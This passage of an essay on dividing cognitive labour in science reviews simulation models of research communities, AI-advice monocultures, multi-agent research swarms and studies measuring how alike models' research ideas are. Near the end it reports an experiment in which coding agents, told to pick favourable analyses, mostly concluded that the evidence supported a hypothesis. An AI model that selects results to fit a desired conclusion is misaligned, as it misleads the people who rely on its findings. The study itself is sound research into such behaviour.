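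Alexander and colleagues also point out that "division of cognitive labor" can mean that scientists work on different approaches or that they have different ways of choosing what to work on. Kitcher's chemists all choose in the same way and still spread over both methods. To show that this can also happen on a landscape, Alexander and colleagues gave every scientist the same rule, adapted from models of bird flocks and schools of fish. Each scientist turns away from a colleague who gets too close in front of her, and otherwise keeps going. A group of 100 such scientists took a median of 37 steps to find both summits, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison slightly favors the new rule, because its scientists occasionally guess the direction of a summit when they are on a hill. Even so, identical researchers can spread out if they know where the others are and have a rule for keeping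 apart, which matters for a research swarm whose agents are copies of one model.

Avoiding approaches that others have tried also carries a risk that the simulations leave out. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, a scientist who visits a square always learns its true height. Alexander and colleagues note that if the first visitor to a summit misjudged its height and published the wrong result, mavericks might stay away for a very long time. The 1954 study of peptic ulcers had a similar effect.

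### When a mixture helps

The idea that some scientists should open up new areas for others to work out in detail may still be right. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) argues that Weisberg and Muldoon missed the benefit of this division because of implausible choices in their model. Her model contains explorers, who look for novel approaches, and extractors, who continue with work that has already proved fruitful. A mixture of the two does better if scientists are flexible enough in choosing new topics and know enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more the mixture helps.

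On Weisberg and Muldoon's grid, followers and mavericks see only the eight squares around them and move one square at a time, so a discovery on the far side of the map cannot attract them. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, adds that a mixture of learning strategies helps only if the community's problems are difficult enough. The case for combining explorers with scientists who build on their work therefore depends on whether scientists can see and reach distant discoveries, and on how difficult their problems are. None of these models gives a ratio that a real community should aim for.

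### Choices that depend on one another

A scientist who reaches the foot of one of Weisberg and Muldoon's hills can get to the top by always going uphill. Alexander and colleagues think real fields have many minor peaks where scientists can get stuck, so they also used NK landscapes, a type of model from theoretical biology.

In an NK landscape, a research strategy consists of N yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^N possible strategies. Each choice contributes an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on that choice and on K of the others. A strategy's score is the average of the N contributions. When K is 0, a scientist can find the best strategy by improving one choice after another. As K grows, she is more likely to reach a strategy that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist.

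A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a team must decide whether to use a new instrument (A), a new kind of sample (B) and a new method of analysis (C). N is 3 because there are three decisions, and K is 1 because the contribution of each also depends on one other. A's contribution depends on B, B's on C, and C's on A.

| New elements adopted | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Score |
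|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A team that starts with none of the new elements scores 0.3. If it changes one thing at a time and always picks the largest improvement, it adopts A and reaches 0.6. It is then stuck, because adding B, adding C or dropping A would each lower its score. The best strategy, adopting B and C without A, scores 0.8, but the team would have to change all three choices to reach it.

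The team would have done better to begin with a smaller improvement. If it adopts either B or C first, the only further improvement is to add the other, which takes it to 0.8. If many teams start from the same place and all choose the largest improvement, they all get stuck at 0.6. If each team instead accepts the first improvement it finds, about two thirds of them reach 0.8, and the rest can then copy them. Wu's *Better than Best* (2024) is about how a community can benefit in this way when its members adopt better options instead of always adopting the best one.

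On an NK landscape, copying a change that helped one team can hurt another. For example, C improved one team's work but would make things worse for a team that has adopted A. Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who all adopted any change that had helped one of them. When they filled the tables of contributions with random numbers, with N at 24 and K at 8, copying made almost no difference to the average score, which was 0.70 with copying and 0.68 without. On a landscape where similar strategies had similar scores, with N at 96 and K at 8, copying raised the average only from 0.90 to 0.93, but scientists needed about 250 steps instead of almost 1,000. Scientists therefore can't easily know in advance whether to copy each other's successes, because that depends on the shape of a landscape they have not yet explored.

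### The same advice for everyone

Many scientists now get advice from the same few AI systems. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses an NK landscape to study how this might affect a research community. The paper responds to Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's concern that scientists using AI tools may all come to work in the same way while believing they are exploring every possibility.

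The simulated community has 100 research teams, each facing 20 yes-or-no choices. Ten are computational, such as how to analyze data, and the AI tool can advise only on these. The other ten concern the design of animal studies, whether patients will keep taking a drug, and the like. Each team starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to explore 5, 10 or 15 choices by itself. K is either 5 or 9.

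In each round, a team does one of three things. With a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, it looks at the teams linked to it and copies the entire strategy of the best one, if that would raise its score. Otherwise, it asks the AI tool for advice with a probability that Fazelpour and colleagues call the use rate, which they varied from 0.125 to 0.875. If it does not ask, it tries changing one of the choices within its expertise. A team accepts only changes that raise its score, but a failed attempt still uses up the round.

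Fazelpour and colleagues also varied how far teams could treat the two halves of the problem separately. They measured this by modularity, the proportion of dependencies that stay within the same half. With K at 9, each contribution depends on ten choices, its own and nine others. All ten are in the same half when modularity is 1, and an average of seven are when it is 0.7. They tried values from 0.6 to 1, ran each setting 1,000 times, and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities that had no AI tool.

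To measure diversity, they counted the choices on which two teams differed (the Hamming distance) and averaged this count over all pairs of teams. They did this every round and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that teams stayed different for longer before agreeing on one strategy, which they nearly always did within 100 rounds.

The simplest tool recommends the same ten computational choices to everyone, those of the team with the highest score. With K at 9 and teams that could explore ten choices, the tool helped when modularity was 0.8 or more, especially if teams used it at low or moderate rates. At 0.7 or less, it helped very little at best and did harm when teams used it often. Diversity fell in every setting, by an average of 25 percent.

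Fazelpour and colleagues give two explanations for the harm. When the halves are fairly separate, or teams ask the tool often, many teams take its advice and soon settle on a strategy that is good but not the best. When the halves depend heavily on each other, the advice often doesn't suit a team's other ten choices, so the team rejects it and loses a round in which it could have explored. The communities that benefited from the tool also lost diversity, but they did so by agreeing on better strategies, so a loss of diversity is not always bad.

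The tool's value also depended on what teams could do without it. In the first tenth of the rounds, it gave a substantial advantage to teams that could explore 5 choices and to teams that could explore 15. By the end, the 5-choice teams still had a small advantage, but the 15-choice teams had often fallen behind communities without the tool, a reversal that would not have shown up in a short trial.

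### Randomized and personalized advice

Varying the advice might keep teams from converging. Fazelpour and colleagues tested a tool that picks a team at random from the top tenth and recommends that team's computational choices. The tool continued to help even if teams used it often when the two halves of the problem were completely separate, but like uniform advice, it was useless or harmful when the halves were closely connected. The recommendations were more varied, but they still reflected other teams' circumstances.

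The third tool uses all 20 of a team's choices to recommend the one computational change that would raise that team's score the most. It improved results over a much wider range of modularity and rates of use. At low rates of use, diversity stayed the same or rose slightly, because different teams received different suggestions.

Personalized advice is fitted to the team, but it also changes only one of the team's ten computational choices, while uniform advice replaces all ten. To separate these two differences, Fazelpour and colleagues tested another tool that replaces all ten choices with another team's, picking the set that would work best for the team asking. It did much better than uniform advice, so fitting the advice to the team accounts for much of the difference between personalized and uniform advice.

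Personalized advice helped least when the two halves were completely separate. One possible reason is the trap in the three-choice example. A tool that always recommends the largest immediate improvement can lead a team to a minor peak. Fazelpour and colleagues cite Wu for a similar effect. A tool that could recommend two changes at once did better. The other possible reason is that a team learns nothing about the rest of its problem while it is asking about the computational half. Communities gained considerably more from the tool when three quarters of each team's own expertise lay in the half the tool could not help with.

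This suggests that scientists should put more of their own effort into the parts of a problem where AI cannot help. Fazelpour and colleagues add that communities often create modularity themselves, through standards, protocols and the way they divide up a project. A field that wants to use uniform advice might therefore have to reorganize its work first.

As teams used each of the three tools more, their performance rose and then fell. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that this could become a tragedy of the commons, in which each team asks for advice because it helps in the short run, while the community loses the exploration it needs. They did not simulate this. Each simulated team tries only to raise its own score and gains nothing by being first, so it lacks the incentive that leads Kitcher's chemists to avoid a crowded method.

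The personalized tool also has unrealistically good information. It has a complete description of each team's work and the true results of changes that nobody has tried, while the uniform tool can only pass on what some team is already doing. The personalized tool's advantage therefore reflects this extra information as well as better-fitting advice. When Fazelpour and colleagues made the tool sometimes recommend a random change, it did slightly worse but the pattern stayed the same. Bad advice would also do more damage in reality, because a real team might follow it for years, while the simulated teams recognize it immediately and lose one round.

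The teams in the simulation represent people who use an AI tool for part of their work, whereas the AI agents in a research swarm may make all the choices themselves. If the agents all consult a shared record and adopt the current best result, their situation is much like that of teams that all receive the same advice. But the simulated teams begin with random strategies and different expertise, while copies of one model may begin with similar ideas and have the same weaknesses. An operator therefore cannot use the losses of diversity in the simulation to estimate how much diversity a swarm has at the start or how much it would lose.

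## How fast results should spread through a research community

In the landscape models, a scientist who tries an approach learns its true value. In real research, chance affects the results, so a good approach can look bad in its first few trials. If everyone hears about those trials at once, they may all drop the approach, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used a simulation to test whether scientists might do better as a group if they knew less about one another's results. He took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who illustrated it with the example of African farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop.

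### An old treatment and a new one

Medical researchers can use an old treatment or a new one. They know that the old one works half the time, so using it teaches them nothing new about its success rate. The new treatment has a success rate of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is small. The researchers don't know which, but in the simulations the new treatment is the better one.

Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Every round then has three steps:

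- Each researcher gives n patients the treatment she thinks is better, which is the new one if her belief is above 0.5.
- She sees her own results and those of the researchers she has links to.
- She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds, meaning the belief divided by one minus the belief. If the new treatment succeeds s times in n trials, then

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

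The odds rise if the treatment worked more than half the time and fall if it worked less often. A run ends when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new treatment is better, or when everyone uses the old one, because no further evidence can then arrive.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) gives the usual settings as ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000. These settings make the problem very hard, because the new treatment succeeds 501 times in 1,000 on average, but by chance it succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46 percent of batches.

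### One unlucky round

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers, A, B, C and D. Only C and D think the new treatment is better, so only they test it. Both get results that count slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds in the treatment's favor by two thirds.

If all four share their results, everyone's odds fall by this factor twice. Even D, the most enthusiastic, now puts the probability that the new treatment is better below 0.5. So all four use the old treatment, and the group has lost the better one for good. Two such unlucky results happen together 16 percent of the time.

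Now suppose the four form a ring with C and D opposite each other. A and B are each linked to both C and D, but C and D don't see each other's results.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After the round, if everyone shares | After the round, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D still prefers the new treatment and tests it again. If each further experiment is as informative as the first, it has a 60 percent chance of favoring the new treatment. Three favorable results in a row would raise B's belief to 0.59, and B would start testing too. C would then see B's results. But if D's next result is unfavorable, D gives up and the ring fails as well. The chance that D never gives up is at least one in three, whereas when everyone shared results, the new treatment had no chance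 after the first round.

Each scientist in Zollman's model works on the approach she believes is best, unlike Kitcher's chemists, who seek prizes. The group stays divided because its members have seen different evidence.

### Speed against accuracy

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three kinds of network. In the ring, each researcher is linked to her two neighbors. The wheel is a ring in which one member is linked to everyone, and in the complete network everyone is linked to everyone else. Over 10,000 runs for each setting, the ring reached the truth most often and the complete network least often. The complete network was by far the fastest, and the wheel ranked second in both accuracy and speed.

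He then tried every possible network of three to six people and found that groups with fewer links were generally more accurate. Six-person networks succeeded between 80 and 90 percent of the time, and their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. In four of the five most accurate networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest linked every pair of members, or nearly every pair.

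After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatments in a complete six-person network as in the most accurate six-person network. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was also almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

All of this applies when the new treatment is better. When it is worse, every network ends up with the right answer, because anyone who uses the new treatment keeps learning about it until she stops using it, and extra links only save time. Sharing less therefore protects a community against one kind of mistake, rejecting a good new treatment, but it slows learning whether or not the new treatment is good.

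Philosophers have often used the 1954 study of peptic ulcers as a real-world example of this mistake. But medical papers from the decade before the study suggest that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If so, the study may have kept the hypothesis out of favor, but the case is poor evidence that results spread too fast. Clear historical examples may be hard to find.

### Where the effect disappears

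Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same however large the difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range, with success rates for the new treatment from 0.501 to 0.7 and communities of 4 to 100 researchers. They never found that the complete network beat the ring, but over most of the range they found no difference between the two.

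With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and zero at 52.5 percent and above. The advantage disappears because misleading batches become uncommon as the treatment's success rate rises. About a quarter of batches are misleading at 51 percent, but only about one in twenty at 52.5 percent. Smaller batches make the ring's advantage larger, because researchers then change their minds after short runs of unreliable data.

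The advantage shrinks in larger communities, because their members together collect enough data to outweigh bad luck. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few communities would accept that delay to avoid an error that happens in less than 1 percent of runs.

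Sharing less therefore helps only when the options are nearly equally good, the community is small and each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities meet these conditions, and they conclude that the effect deserves less worry than it had received. They also point out that the remedy is odd because it withholds data from researchers when data are scarcest.

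### Copying on a rugged landscape

Fast communication can also do harm when results contain no errors. David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed this in 2007 with groups searching an NK landscape, where the value of each choice depends on the other choices. Groups with fewer links took longer but found better solutions. Fazelpour and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how often research teams copied one another. More copying brought faster gains at first, but it cut exploration short and pushed the community toward inferior solutions.

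In the medical example, the group believes something false about a treatment, and data from more patients would correct it. More accurate measurement would not help on the landscape, because everybody already knows exactly how good the leading strategy is and can still end up on a minor peak by copying it.

Some evidence from people fits both kinds of simulation. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which Mason, Jones and Goldstone asked volunteers to search a space for high payoffs. Groups with fewer connections seemed to do better on the more difficult searches.

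### Other ways to keep a disagreement going

A community benefits from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rival approaches and then gives way to agreement. Cutting links between researchers is one way to get it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving group decisions work by maintaining this diversity. Its examples include people who are slow to change their behavior, messages that contain errors, and networks with few links.

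Stubbornness also works in the treatment model. In 2010 Zollman extended the model so that researchers were unsure about both treatments and could hold their first opinions more or less firmly. Groups of seven did best in a ring when those opinions were weak, but in a complete network when they were as firm as if they rested on thousands of earlier patients. The complete network did best then because nobody gave up on a treatment too early and everyone had enough evidence to change her mind eventually. Stubborn researchers in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness and limited communication are therefore alternative remedies, and a community that adopts both may never agree.

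Philosophers have found similar benefits in models with mild confirmation bias, with distrust between groups, and with companies that read public research but keep their own results secret. Few people would recommend most of these as policies. Secrecy, for instance, helps only the companies. Everyone else has less evidence, so they keep testing weak options for longer, and the companies learn from those tests without sharing their own results.

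Asking some researchers to test the less popular option is more practical. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight researchers usually choose the option with the better record but sometimes try the other one. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model and found that the ring did better when researchers tried the other option 5 percent of the time, while the complete network did better at 35 percent. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. If people explore enough on their own, sharing everything does no harm and lets everyone use all the data. A funder can pay for this exploration, and a field can get part of the same protection by requiring more data before accepting or rejecting a theory.

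### Sixteen agents and an archive

AI agents can share every result as soon as they get it, as Anthropic's nine copies of Claude could on their forum. Two groups of researchers have compared agents that share results with agents that work alone.

In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) built a system called ASCollab and gave its 16 agents data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a lymphoma. They set no research question and asked the agents only for findings that were new, well supported and important. All the agents ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but their instructions gave each one its own expertise and style of work.

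In each of 40 rounds, every agent wrote a report on a new finding. Two other agents reviewed each report, and a separate agent then ranked it against other reports on related subjects. The higher-ranked half went into an archive that all the agents could search. Agents could also look one another up by expertise and invite each other to collaborate.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran agents with the same settings and computing budget but without the archive or the list of colleagues, so each agent could build only on its own past work. A specialist rated the 25 top-ranked findings from each group for novelty and for quality, each on a scale of 1 to 5. To measure diversity, the researchers looked at which genes the findings involved and mapped the summaries by similarity.

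The networked agents' findings scored higher on both novelty and quality and involved a wider range of genes, while the isolated agents gradually converged on the same few subjects. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings were near-duplicates, so Liu and colleagues had to filter out the repeats to get 25 different findings. The networked agents' top 25 contained no duplicates.

Sharing helped produce one of the networked findings. One agent linked two genes to kidney cancer through ferroptosis, an iron-dependent form of cell death. Another agent extended the link to a larger group of genes, and other scientists later published part of the same result independently.

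The ratings are subjective, and nobody has tested the findings in a laboratory. The comparison also removes several features at once. Reviewers in the network could search the archive and mark down a report that repeated earlier work, so the absence of duplicates may be partly due to the reviewing as well as to what the agents chose to study.

### Teams that form themselves

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested a system whose agents share much more. It normally has nine agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments and six other agents carry them out. All the agents can see the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a forum where they criticize one another's proposals, and lists of dead ends. No agent is in charge. The agents discuss possible directions, form teams around them, and reopen the discussion when a team stops making progress.

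One task was to improve the training of a small language model. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Starting from 0.998, the team reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while Autoresearch, a system in which a single agent tries one change after another, needed 65. Both systems then started from a program that the team had already improved to 0.9777, with the same list of approaches that had failed. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, although one of the seven was only a remeasurement of the starting program. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments.

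Those figures compare a team with one agent, so they are weak evidence about communication between agents. Gao and colleagues also ran more useful comparisons, using versions of the team with parts removed. In one version, agents kept the shared record but could not comment on each other's proposals and results. In another, each agent worked alone and shared nothing. Every setup had the same budget for experiments.

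| Task | Full team | Shared record, no comments | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

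The full team did best on all four tasks, but the value of sharing varied widely. Agents working alone did very badly on communication between cells and almost as well as the full team on the heart-channel task. On two tasks, agents working alone did better than agents who had the shared record but could not discuss it. This may be because agents settle on the same ideas too early when they share a record without criticism. It could also be chance, since the scores come without any measure of variation between runs. The full team also used more language-model computing than the single-agent system, because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the amount of reasoning.

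### Whether the agents contradict the model

Most of the apparent conflict between these results and those for the ring and the complete network comes from what the experiments compared. The isolated agents in both experiments had no links at all, whereas even the sparsest networks Zollman recommends connect everybody indirectly, so good results eventually reach the whole group. He warns against cutting a network into separate parts, and nothing in his model suggests that isolated agents should do well.

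Isolation also protects only the differences that already exist. The medical researchers begin with random beliefs, but agents that run the same model may have few differences to protect. This may explain why Liu and colleagues' isolated agents kept arriving at the same findings, even though their instructions differed.

The networked agents also used information in a way that the model leaves out. In the model, a medical researcher who hears about a colleague's result can only become more or less confident in one of two treatments. An agent with a record of past experiments can see what a colleague has already tried and choose something else. Gao and colleagues built this into their system, whose analysts prioritize little-explored directions. A shared record can spread researchers out, as the rule borrowed from bird flocks did on the landscape, provided they don't just use it to copy the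 leader.

Some of the findings agree with the model, which predicts that groups that share more will be faster. Both AI experiments stopped after a fixed and fairly small amount of work, and the damage from sharing also appears late on Lazer and Friedman's landscapes. A swarm that leads after 100 experiments could still fall behind a less connected one after several thousand, but neither AI experiment ran long enough to show whether this happens.

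The danger of an unlucky early result probably depends on the task. Repeating an automatic score often takes little effort, so many agent experiments are among the easy problems where Rosenstock and colleagues found no effect. But the last improvements to the language model averaged less than 0.001 each, and chance differences between training runs matter at that scale. Gao and colleagues therefore have agents repeat an apparent improvement with a different random starting point if it is small enough to be noise. Repeating apparent successes does not prevent agents from wrongly rejecting a good idea, which is how the medical researchers fail. A good change that did badly once could end up on the list of dead ends, where every team would see it and avoid it.

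To test the model on agents, an operator would have to keep the agents and the budget the same and vary only how soon, or how widely, the agents share results. Asaria and colleagues could vary this in Research City, their society of agents, where labs share results at periodic conferences so that they can test different approaches before learning which one is ahead. They list the best frequency of communication as an open problem and have not yet compared Research City with a swarm on the same computing budget.

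## How alike the research ideas of AI agents are

Copies of one AI model may differ little from the start, unlike the researchers in these simulations. Several groups have measured how much AI models' ideas vary, usually by asking for a hypothesis or a project many times and comparing the answers.

### Four thousand ideas from one model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made an early measurement in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced, for projects on seven topics in how to instruct language models. It produced 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Each request included ten relevant papers, chosen at random from a longer list, and the titles of all earlier ideas, which the model was supposed to avoid repeating.

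Si and colleagues looked for duplicates with a text embedding, a program that turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after reading pairs of ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 percent, were not duplicates. Each batch added fewer new ideas until the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

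The count of 200 distinct ideas is more informative than the 5 percent, because the percentage depends on how many ideas were requested. A model that runs out of ideas after 200 would score 5 percent on 4,000 requests but 20 percent on 1,000. The count itself depends on the threshold for treating two ideas as duplicates. There is also no human figure to compare it with, because the 49 experts in the study wrote one idea each. A person who had to write 4,000 ideas on one topic would surely repeat herself too.

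In the same study, expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the model's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. A model can produce duplicates and still get high ratings for novelty, because reviewers compare an idea with what they have read, and the model can propose the same unusual idea many times. High novelty ratings do not guarantee good research. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the human ideas scored higher than the model's on many measures.

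### Twelve models from four companies

An operator might get more varied ideas by using models from several companies. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, reported in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They used twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and GPT-5. Four of the twelve were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

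The models worked from 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 papers from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out which hypothesis the experiments tested. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other task, a model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that would extend the work, which leaves much more room for variety. Every model did each task ten times per paper with identical instructions, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total.

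The table gives the average cosine similarity between hypotheses about the same paper.

| Task | Papers | Same model | Different models, same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the hypothesis | Materials science | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Recover the hypothesis | Biology | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Propose a new hypothesis | Materials science | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Propose a new hypothesis | Biology | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

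The new hypotheses are more varied than the recovered ones, but Bisht and colleagues had expected a much larger difference. Answers from two different companies' models are almost as similar as two answers from one model. The similarity is 0.64 for different companies and 0.72 for one model in materials science, and 0.69 and 0.76 in biology. Most of this small drop in similarity comes from using a second model, and choosing one from another company lowers it by only a further 0.02.

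### Counting distinct hypotheses

An average similarity of 0.64 does not tell an operator how many different ideas she has. Bisht and colleagues therefore also used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. To calculate it for n hypotheses, one writes down the similarity of every pair in an n-by-n table, divides each entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1 and show how evenly the set spreads over independent directions. The score is

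V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If ten hypotheses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If the ten have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so together they count as about 1.75 hypotheses.

In materials science, ten new hypotheses from a single model had an average score of 2.9, and taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised it to 3.6. In biology the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The gain is real, since the score went up for every paper, but it is small. Bisht and colleagues also scored sets of ten hypotheses about ten different papers, which averaged 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology. Replacing one model with ten closes about a fifth of the gap to that level in materials science and a tenth in biology.

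The Vendi scores add little independent evidence because they come from the same similarities as the table, so any fault in the embedding would affect both measures. If every pair in a set of ten had exactly the average similarity for materials science, the score would be 3.1 for one model and 3.8 for models from different companies, close to what Bisht and colleagues found.

### Whether similar texts mean similar approaches

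Bisht and colleagues checked that the embedding does not simply place all scientific writing close together. New hypotheses about different papers had an average similarity of only 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology. They also checked whether the length of the hypotheses explained the result. Models that wrote longer hypotheses produced ones that were more similar to each other, but length was only weakly related to how much a model's hypotheses resembled those of other models.

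These checks show that the embedding can distinguish between subjects, but not that it can distinguish between approaches to the same subject, which is what matters for the division of cognitive labor. A proposal to find the structure of a molecule with X-rays and a proposal to find it by building models would name the same molecule, cite the same earlier work and share most of their vocabulary. An embedding could rate them as close even though Kitcher's chemists would see them as rivals. Two hypotheses that extend the same paper will always have a good deal in common, so part of the 0.64 comes from the paper. An embedding could also rate two hypotheses as far apart when two models describe the same idea in very different words.

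Specialists could settle this by sorting a sample of the hypotheses according to the mechanism or method each proposes. It would also help to have ten scientists read each paper and each write a hypothesis. Without hypotheses from people to compare against, the experiment shows that adding models brings little variety, but not that the models are less varied than people.

Each answer in the experiment also came from a model that could not see the other answers. Agents with a shared record can look for something new, although the list of earlier titles did not prevent duplicates in the 2024 study.

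### Possible causes

Companies usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better. Bisht and colleagues suspect that this second stage, called preference training, pushes models toward familiar ideas that most experts would approve of. They cite Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such training reduces the variety of a model's output.

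That finding is about the range of answers from one model, whereas Bisht and colleagues found that different models give similar answers. They say only that their result is "consistent with" an effect of preference training, and they did not test any model from before that training. Other causes could produce the same pattern. The companies train their models on much of the same scientific literature, in which some ideas are far more common than others. A model trained on another model's output can also become more like that model. Some extensions of a paper may be so obvious that any competent reader would think of them.

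Running the experiment on one model before and after preference training would help separate these causes. Companies could change how they do preference training if it is responsible. The remedy is less clear if the cause is the literature, and human scientists who read the same papers probably share the problem. Bisht and colleagues fear, for example, that every model will recommend solid battery materials from the few families of compounds that dominate published research.

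### Agents that choose their own methods

Agents that carry out a whole study make many more choices than a model that writes one hypothesis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, a task that 73 teams of human researchers had already done. The task was to test, using survey data, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole study 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents with 20 randomly chosen human teams.

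Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical analyses per study, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded whether each analysis had each of 174 features, such as including a particular country or using a particular estimation method. They compared pairs of analyses by Jaccard similarity, the number of features both have divided by the number that at least one has. This measure avoids the difficulty with embeddings because it compares the choices directly.

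| Analyses compared | Median Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it, which is true of the number of analyses. Measured by similarity, however, Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams and Codex was clearly less varied. The similarity figures combine pairs from the same study with pairs from different studies, so they do not directly show how much one copy of an agent differs from another. Neither agent settled on a single standard method, though one might have expected them to, given the hivemind experiment.

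The agents made some narrower choices than the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's did. But Claude Code's main analysis included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, which none of the sampled human teams did. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, even though different companies made them.

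Although the methods varied, most analyses by both agents and by the human teams found no clear effect of immigration in either direction. Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 studies that the evidence supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3 of 20. Among the human teams, 8 of 72 had reached that conclusion.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The estimates hardly moved, and the change in conclusions was small enough to be due to chance. When the agents were told to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported it in 18 of 20 studies, although its estimates had changed little. The number of Codex studies that reached this conclusion rose only from 3 to 5.

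Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to plans that no longer stated in advance what would count as support. That can be only part of the explanation, because the number of plans without such a rule rose only from 9 to 12, and at least 6 of the 8 studies that did state a rule must also have ended in support. An instruction to select favorable results is also an extreme case, and an agent that obeys it has done what its user asked.

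In a research swarm, one operator may write the instructions for every agent. The agents could then use many different methods and still all lean toward the conclusion the instructions favor, and a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The experiment is weaker evidence about how agents would choose what to study, because Alizadeh and colleagues supplied both the hypothesis and the data.

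### Theories by people and by models

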